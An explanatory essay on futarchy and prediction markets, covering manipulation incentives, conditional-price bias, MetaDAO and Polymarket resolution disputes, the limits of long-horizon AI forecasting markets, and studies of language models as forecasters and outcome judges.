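The best share of wealth for a trader to stake is r = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the trader's estimate of the probability and c is the price. A trader who puts A's probability at 50% and can buy at 40 cents should stake 0.1/0.6, or one sixth of their wealth. Suppose others then buy until A is at 47% and B is at 48%. A little more buying of A would reverse the decision, but at 47 cents the best stake is only 0.03/0.53, or 5.7%. An attacker who wants B for private reasons can bet everything. Buterin concludes that the attacker's advantage can easily exceed 20 to 1.

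The formula alone gives an advantage of about 18 (1 divided by 0.0566). The attacker must also pay 53 cents to take the other side of each 47-cent share, which lowers the advantage to about 16. Buterin gets past 20 by adding the cost of locking up money and the tendency of most people to bet less than the Kelly criterion recommends. Both effects are realistic, but he doesn't quantify them.

The attacker's advantage also shrinks quickly when the right answer is clearer. If the trader thought A had a 70% chance, the best stake at 47 cents would be 43%, and the advantage would be only about 2 to 1. So manipulation is cheapest when the options are close, which is also when a wrong choice does less harm, though five percentage points can still matter a lot in a national policy.

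A commenter on Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) pointed out another way that called-off bets help the attacker. If the attacker drives down A's price until the market rejects A, all bets on A are void, so the people who correctly bought A at a discount make no profit. The attacker can still lose money on overpriced shares in B, because those bets stand.

Hanson's answer is that anyone who manipulates a price away from the best estimate offers a profit to whoever pushes it back. Buterin's 2014 essay reports that Hanson and the economist David Friedman made this argument in a debate. The decision should depend on an average price over some period, so that other traders have time to correct the price. In a model in Hanson's slides, if traders know how strongly others want to bias the price, they can allow for it and the price is unaffected. If they do not know, the price becomes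 less accurate, but no more likely to be too high than too low. The manipulators' money also makes the market more attractive to well-informed traders.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much money those traders would bring. In a large public market, they might well have 16 times the attacker's wealth. They seem very unlikely to have that much on Augur, where a co-founder of Ethereum could find the same obvious bet available week after week.

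Hanson tested his claim with Ryan Oprea and David Porter in a laboratory study published in 2006. Some traders had a financial reason to raise the price. The others allowed for this, and prices remained as accurate as before. But Rasooly and Rozzi note in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) that laboratory studies typically involve students betting on abstract questions, such as the number of balls in an urn, in at most a handful of markets.

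They ran a much larger test on Manifold, a website where people bet mostly with play money. In each of 817 markets, they either placed a bet that raised or lowered the price by five percentage points, or did nothing. Other traders reversed part of the change, quickly in the first week and more slowly after that, but the effect was still visible 60 days later. A follow-up in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars had broadly similar results. Prices recovered more in markets with more traders, more activity or a matching market on another site.

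The two options in Buterin's example are also five points apart, and a futarchy that decided after two weeks would have chosen between them before the effect wore off. The test is not entirely fair to Hanson, since no decision depended on these prices and Manifold's traders had no particular reason to suspect manipulation. Still, Augur's markets had few traders, as did the Manifold markets that recovered least.

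### Do conditional prices show cause and effect?

Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, raises an objection that applies even without market manipulation. A conditional price reflects what traders would expect after learning that a decision had been made, which can differ from what the decision would cause. Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but have heard a rumour that the chair of its board hates him and might damage the company to hurt him. If the chair fires Musk, the rumour is more likely to be true, so traders should expect a lower share price if he goes, even though they think firing him would in itself raise it.

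Letting the market make the decision does not solve the problem. Dynomight imagines a market that will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price, pay $1 per share if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice because it lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. But if traders expect to learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes, they should pay more for B, because even at 90 cents a share they are unlikely to lose money. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the market will flip it, and they will collect $1 per share. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get a refund.

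Manifold user Bolton Bailey set up this market, and traders soon bid coin B up to 90%, as the site's newsletter reported in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix the problem as long as cancelled bets are refunded. Two people who agree about what will happen if their bets stand will pay the same price, even if they disagree about what would have happened otherwise, and therefore about how good the option is.

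Dynomight accepted that prices in Bailey's market were right by the time it closed, because traders knew the truth about coin B by then. But Dynomight also described a version that could close on any day without warning, so that the distortion would last to the end. Hanson, who had discussed the underlying problem since 1999, replied to both versions in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Hanson argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information appears, and then someone decides, in that order. If the time of the decision is uncertain, Hanson would hold a separate market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option.

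*Decision Selection Bias*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, recommends several precautions. Decision makers should trade in the market, so that prices reflect what they know. The decision should be made at an announced time, using prices from a short period just before it. The system should also reject about 5% of approved proposals at random, so that a rejection doesn't always signal bad news. Hanson accepts that random rejection corrects only the estimate for rejected proposals.

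These precautions answer the coin examples, but a short measuring period conflicts with Hanson's defence against manipulation. Averaging prices over two weeks gives honest traders time to correct an attack, but it also allows two weeks for new information to arrive. The precautions would have been even harder to apply on Augur, where the decision maker would often have been a government or company unconnected with the market that knew things its traders did not. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further than Dynomight, arguing that the distortion does not depend on a fact from outside the market, such as the nature of a trick coin.

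### What working futarchies have shown

MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, uses markets to decide what to do and measures success by the price of its own token, META. For each proposal, traders exchange META and dollars in a "pass" market and a "fail" market. According to Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy*, a program carries out the proposal if META's average price is at least 3% higher in the pass market than in the fail market. Trades in the market for the outcome that doesn't happen have no effect.

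This design does not need an oracle like Augur's. Traders in the winning market end up with real META or real dollars, so nobody has to report whether the policy succeeded. This works only because the goal is a token price. A city that wanted less traffic would still need someone to measure it and report the result honestly.

MetaDAO's markets have overruled its managers. They once approved destroying some of its tokens against the team's wishes. They also rejected a plan to sell $6 million of new META to two venture capital firms at 30–40% below the market price, as The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reported. That was a fairly easy case, since the discount would have come at existing holders' expense, and an ordinary vote might have had the same result. mtnCapital, a fund that used the same system, closed and returned its holders' money after its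 market approved doing so.

A market's approval does not guarantee that a proposal will be carried out. In June 2026 the market for the ZKFG token approved an offer to buy out the token's holders, but nobody carried it out. A later version passed, according to Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take Private as ZKFG-008 Passes*.

The sums remain small. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counted eight projects at the end of 2025, up from two a quarter earlier, and said trading on proposals had risen from $205,000 to $3.6 million. MetaDAO's revenue then fell by almost 80% to $556,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*. According to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 blockchain organisations by October 2026, an average of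 about $2.3 million each. Gnosis has returned to the idea more cautiously. As kas.eth's *GIP-145* describes, its members approved a nine-month trial with $100,000 to provide liquidity. Markets will estimate how each proposal would affect the price of Gnosis's token, but members will still vote as usual.

None of this shows that markets make better decisions than votes, because nobody can see what a rejected proposal would have done. Hanson's random rejections would help, since one could compare approved proposals that went ahead with approved ones that did not. At a rate of 5%, it would take about 600 approvals to collect 30 random rejections. Manifold's users tested a decision market where the result was clear, by letting it choose their moves in a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors. They won 4–3, but a player choosing at random would win such a match half the time.

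Live systems have also revived the question of who may write a proposal. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to write a proposal so that the token trades higher in the pass market without the proposal adding comparable value. Augur had no one to review proposals first, which the paper concludes is necessary for a secure futarchy based on token prices. Such a futarchy therefore cannot yet be both open to everyone and fully automatic, according to the paper.

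## What did later platforms change, and can they forecast AI?

Augur was designed to need no operator at any stage. Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket, three of the best-known sites for forecasts about AI, each put someone back in charge of at least one stage.

| | Augur | Metaculus | Manifold | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes questions | Anyone | Users and staff, with moderators' approval | Anyone | The company, partly from users' suggestions |
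| Who resolves them | REP holders, if anyone disputes the first report | Staff | The question's writer | Holders of another token, UMA, after repeated disputes |
| What forecasters stake | Cryptocurrency | Points and reputation | Mostly play money | Dollar-backed tokens |
| Where liquidity comes from | Other traders' orders | None needed | A pool of play money | Other traders' orders, which the company rewards |

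Polymarket is the closest to Augur, but its users can only propose questions, as Polymarket's *Suggesting Markets* explains. Augur did not ensure that its markets had liquidity, whereas Polymarket encourages it by paying traders who leave offers open for others to accept, according to its *Liquidity Rewards*. On Manifold, question writers can add play money to a pool that others trade against. Manifold Markets' *What are some best practices when creating markets?* recommends doing this to attract traders. Metaculus needs no liquidity because its users place no bets.

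### What the founders took from Augur

Metaculus started in 2015, three years before Augur opened, so its founders cannot have learned from Augur's record. Manifold, like Augur, lets anyone write a question, but its founders seem to have arrived at this independently. James, one of the three, wrote in the launch announcement that they had no background in prediction markets. The announcement contrasts Manifold with Metaculus, PredictIt and Kalshi (a regulated American exchange), where a small team decided what everyone else could forecast.

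Manifold's founders also took the opposite approach to resolution, by letting each question's writer decide the outcome. James admitted that a writer could be dishonest and that traders would have no recourse. But the rule let people ask questions such as whether the writer would enjoy moving to Miami, which no group of token holders could answer.

Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, had been "one of the biggest users of Augur", according to CoinDesk's speaker biography, *Shayne Coplan*. He criticised Augur's transaction costs in 2020. Polymarket came to run on Polygon, a blockchain with much lower fees than Ethereum's.

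Joey Krug, Augur's co-founder, later became a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund. The firm led a $45 million investment in Polymarket, and Vitalik Buterin also took part, Blockworks' *Funding Wrap* reported. Krug has since said that Augur suffered from low liquidity, a poor user experience and regulatory uncertainty, according to a summary of an interview that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC (2025) published.

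Polymarket made progress on the first two problems, but a better design could not remove the third. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) dates an enforcement action by the American regulator to January 2022. Americans were still barred from the site in August 2025, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

### A bitcoin sale that did not count

Polymarket uses UMA, a separate oracle, to resolve most of its questions. According to Polymarket's documentation, someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750. If nobody challenges the answer within two hours, it becomes final. A challenge leads to a second proposal, and if that is also challenged, UMA's token holders vote. The documentation says anyone can propose an answer, but The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes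 a change that restricts proposals to approved parties.

UMA takes four to six days to settle a disputed question, whereas a single late dispute round on Augur took a week. But UMA's process ends with the vote, so holders who think the majority is wrong cannot move their tokens to a rival version of the platform. Augur's holders could do this in a fork.

In 2026 Polymarket offered a market on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by May 31. On June 1 the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin, for about $2.5 million, between May 26 and May 31. The same day, Polymarket added a note to the market: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Traders twice challenged a proposed answer of No. The question went to a vote, and 98.6% of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds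 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

The Defiant (2026) reported that Yes was trading at 12 cents before the vote. That price was quite a good forecast of the vote, but it was badly misleading as the chance that Strategy had sold bitcoin, since the company had already announced the sale.

The TradeSports contract on North Korea's missile had required official confirmation from the start, but traders on Polymarket complained that the company had added the requirement after they had bet. One, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued that UMA's voters had to follow the note even if they thought the result ridiculous. If so, Polymarket had in effect decided the outcome before the vote began. Nobody could have added a binding note to an Augur market, which protected its traders from late changes but also prevented anyone from repairing a badly worded question, such as the one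 about the 2018 House election.

Similar arguments have held up other large markets. In a market with more than $59 million in bets, traders disagreed about whether a test release made Polymarket's American site "live", according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). A $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement could count as "permanent", according to Dina's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026).

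The voters may also have money at stake. Barron's (2026) examined 50 randomly chosen Polymarket questions that had gone to a vote. In 36 of them, some voters had bets on the question, and they always voted for the answer that would pay them. Someone who sincerely thinks the rules favour No has good reason both to bet on No and to vote for it, so this doesn't prove dishonesty, but it makes Polymarket's description of the voters as impartial hard to accept. Augur's REP holders could also bet on the questions they judged, but they faced the threat of a fork.

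### Does real money make forecasts more accurate?

In 2004 Emile Servan-Schreiber and three colleagues compared forecasts of the same 208 American football games on TradeSports, where people bet real money, and NewsFutures, where they bet play money. The two markets were about equally accurate, and both beat nearly all the individuals in a forecasting contest on the same games.

The researchers suggested that two effects had cancelled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but it also lets rich people move prices even if they have never forecast correctly. On a play-money site, people mostly become rich by forecasting well.

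Football is a favourable test for play money, since anyone can look up bookmakers' odds. Earl Rosenbloom and William Notz compared the same two sites in 2006 and found that the real-money site was significantly more accurate on subjects other than sport. That result is more relevant to AI, where forecasters usually have no bookmakers' odds to copy.

A large real-money market can also be hard to fool. Rahman and colleagues studied a Polymarket question on whom an HBO documentary would identify as the inventor of Bitcoin, which attracted $44 million of trading in 2024. People circulated fabricated evidence, including a fake leak of the film's end credits. None of the four fakes the researchers identified moved the price materially, while most genuine clues did. The study cannot show that real money made the difference, because it covered one market and had no play-money equivalent for comparison,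 but traders with thousands of dollars at risk had an obvious reason to check the evidence.

Money therefore probably helps when information is hard to find and a market has enough traders, but it can't make up for a lack of them, as Augur's record shows.

### Deciding whether general AI has arrived

Questions about AI timelines, meaning when AI will reach a stated capability, are difficult for all these platforms. One of the best known is the Metaculus question on when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". It appears in a reading list in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*.

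The question's rules require a single system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert-minded judges try to tell it from a human using text, images and audio
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic equipment
- average at least 90% on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject
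- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt

OpenAI's o1 model had averaged over 90% on the exam in 2024, which meets only part of the third condition. A system that excelled at everything except building model cars would not count. These rules make the question easier to resolve, but they also limit the forecast to one particular set of skills. A forecaster might reasonably expect AI to transform scientific research years before anyone tests it on building a model car.

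The words "publicly announced" could cause the same trouble as in the Strategy market. A company could build such a system and keep it private, so the answer would depend on when it chose to publish the results.

A Manifold user can avoid writing detailed rules for a market on general AI by promising to judge whether it has arrived. Traders then have to forecast that person's opinion several years from now. Polymarket has often used narrower questions. In 2025, it ran monthly markets on which company's model would lead a public ranking based on users' votes. Such markets settle within weeks, but they provide little evidence about when AI will be able to do most human work.

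Different rules also make it risky to compare forecasts from different platforms. Gebele and Matthes found that prices for equivalent events differed by 2–4% on average across platforms. Other markets look equivalent but measure different things. Kalshi and Polymarket both took bets on New York's highest temperature, but Kalshi used a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used one at LaGuardia Airport. Two questions about "AGI" can easily differ by much more than these temperature markets did.

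### Waiting ten years for a dollar

Even a perfectly worded question is unattractive to bettors if it takes a decade to settle. At 5% interest, a 50% chance of receiving $1 in ten years is worth

0.5 × $1 / 1.05¹⁰ ≈ $0.31

today. A share of Yes and a share of No would each be worth 31 cents to someone who planned to hold it to the end. Yet creating the pair requires a full dollar, so two people who both think the chance is 50% have no reason to bet.

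People might still bet against each other, but only if they disagree sharply. If one thinks the chance of Yes is p and the other thinks the chance of No is q, both can expect to do better than a savings account only if p + q is greater than 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63. For example, one could be 82% sure that general AI will arrive within ten years, and the other 82% sure that it will not. People with more moderate views would stay out unless they expected to sell early at a profit.

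The effect is visible over much shorter periods. In 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that "No" shares sold for about 96 cents for months. A buyer could earn about 4.2%, but had to tie up the money for most of the year. Across many Polymarket questions with a nearly certain answer, the paper found that prices were further below $1 when the wait was longer. Adjusting for the cost of waiting removed between 48% and 88% of this pattern. Much of the apparent doubt in a long-term price may therefore reflect the cost of waiting.

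Polymarket pays a reward of 4% a year on positions in selected markets to keep long-term prices accurate. On a share priced at 50 cents, that is about 2 cents a year. If the reward lasted ten years, it would be worth about 15 cents today and would raise the value of the share from 31 cents to 46. But Polymarket can change the rate at any time, so a trader cannot count on it for a decade.

Metaculus largely avoids this problem, because making a forecast ties up no money. Manifold users bet play money, so they lose no interest on real savings, but they still cannot use play money held in a ten-year bet for other bets. On both sites, long-term forecasts also take years to check, which makes it hard to tell whose deserve attention.

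### Would the winnings be worth having?

A bet on advanced AI may pay out in a world where money matters much less, or where nobody is alive to collect. Suppose a trader thinks general AI has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date, and expects a dollar to be worth half as much to them if it does. Leaving aside the wait, the trader would be equally willing to buy either side when the price of Yes is

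(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3

The market would show 33% even if every trader believed the chance was 50%. Traders who expected a dollar to be worthless after AI arrived would pay nothing for Yes, however likely they thought its arrival was.

The error could also go the other way. Someone who expects AI to take their job might value an extra dollar more in that world, and so pay over 50 cents for Yes as insurance. Nobody can correct the price without knowing what traders expect AI to do to the economy.

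Points and play money reduce this distortion because forecasters are not giving up savings for a future payout. They do not remove it entirely, since a good forecasting record might also lose its value if AI upended society. But a person who gives an honest probability on Metaculus risks very little.

### How well have people forecast AI?

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what people had expected. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

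Some forecasts were far too low. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to such a problem in September 2026. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

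Shorter-term forecasts look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%. Respondents were also fairly close on most other tests, though they underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. Forecasters seem to have been reasonably good at predicting the next few months but much worse at predicting how far AI would advance when progress sped up.

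Todd's review compares predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd, so it doesn't test Metaculus, Manifold or Polymarket. It still weakens the case for trusting a forecast just because many people contributed to it. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but most of these forecasters erred in the same direction. In a market, someone who expected faster progress could have profited by correcting the price. Benchmark scores would suit such a market well because they are precise and questions about next year's scores settle soon enough to attract traders.

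### AI systems as traders and judges

AI systems could supply some of the traders that obscure questions lack, since they can study thousands of markets cheaply. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues tested a system that searched for news and then estimated probabilities for questions from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and two other sites. It was less accurate overall than the human crowds, with an average squared error of 0.179 compared with their 0.149. Models have improved greatly since then. The system also placed no bets, and good average accuracy isn't enough to make money. A trader must also find prices that are wrong by more than the cost of trading, and enough people willing to take the other side.

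Researchers have also tested whether AI can judge outcomes, which could replace token holders who have bets on the result. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gave three language models the same search results for 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already resolved. The best single model agreed with Kalshi 82.4% of the time. Combining the models' separate answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised this only to 83.4% because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

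Letting the models debate reduced their accuracy to about 76%, because some replaced correct answers with wrong ones that other models gave confidently. A more promising approach was to accept only unanimous, highly confident answers and send the remaining questions to people. This covered 47% of questions with 97.9% accuracy, so about 21 in every 1,000 automatic decisions would still have paid the wrong side.

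Newer models would probably do better than the small, older ones in this test, but the difficulty also depends on the type of question. The models were right more than 92% of the time on sport and finance, where official results are easy to find, but less than 67% of the time on companies and cryptocurrency. Only ten questions concerned science and technology, so the test provides little evidence about whether AI could resolve a question about AI timelines. An AI judge might also be made by a company whose system was the subject of the bet.
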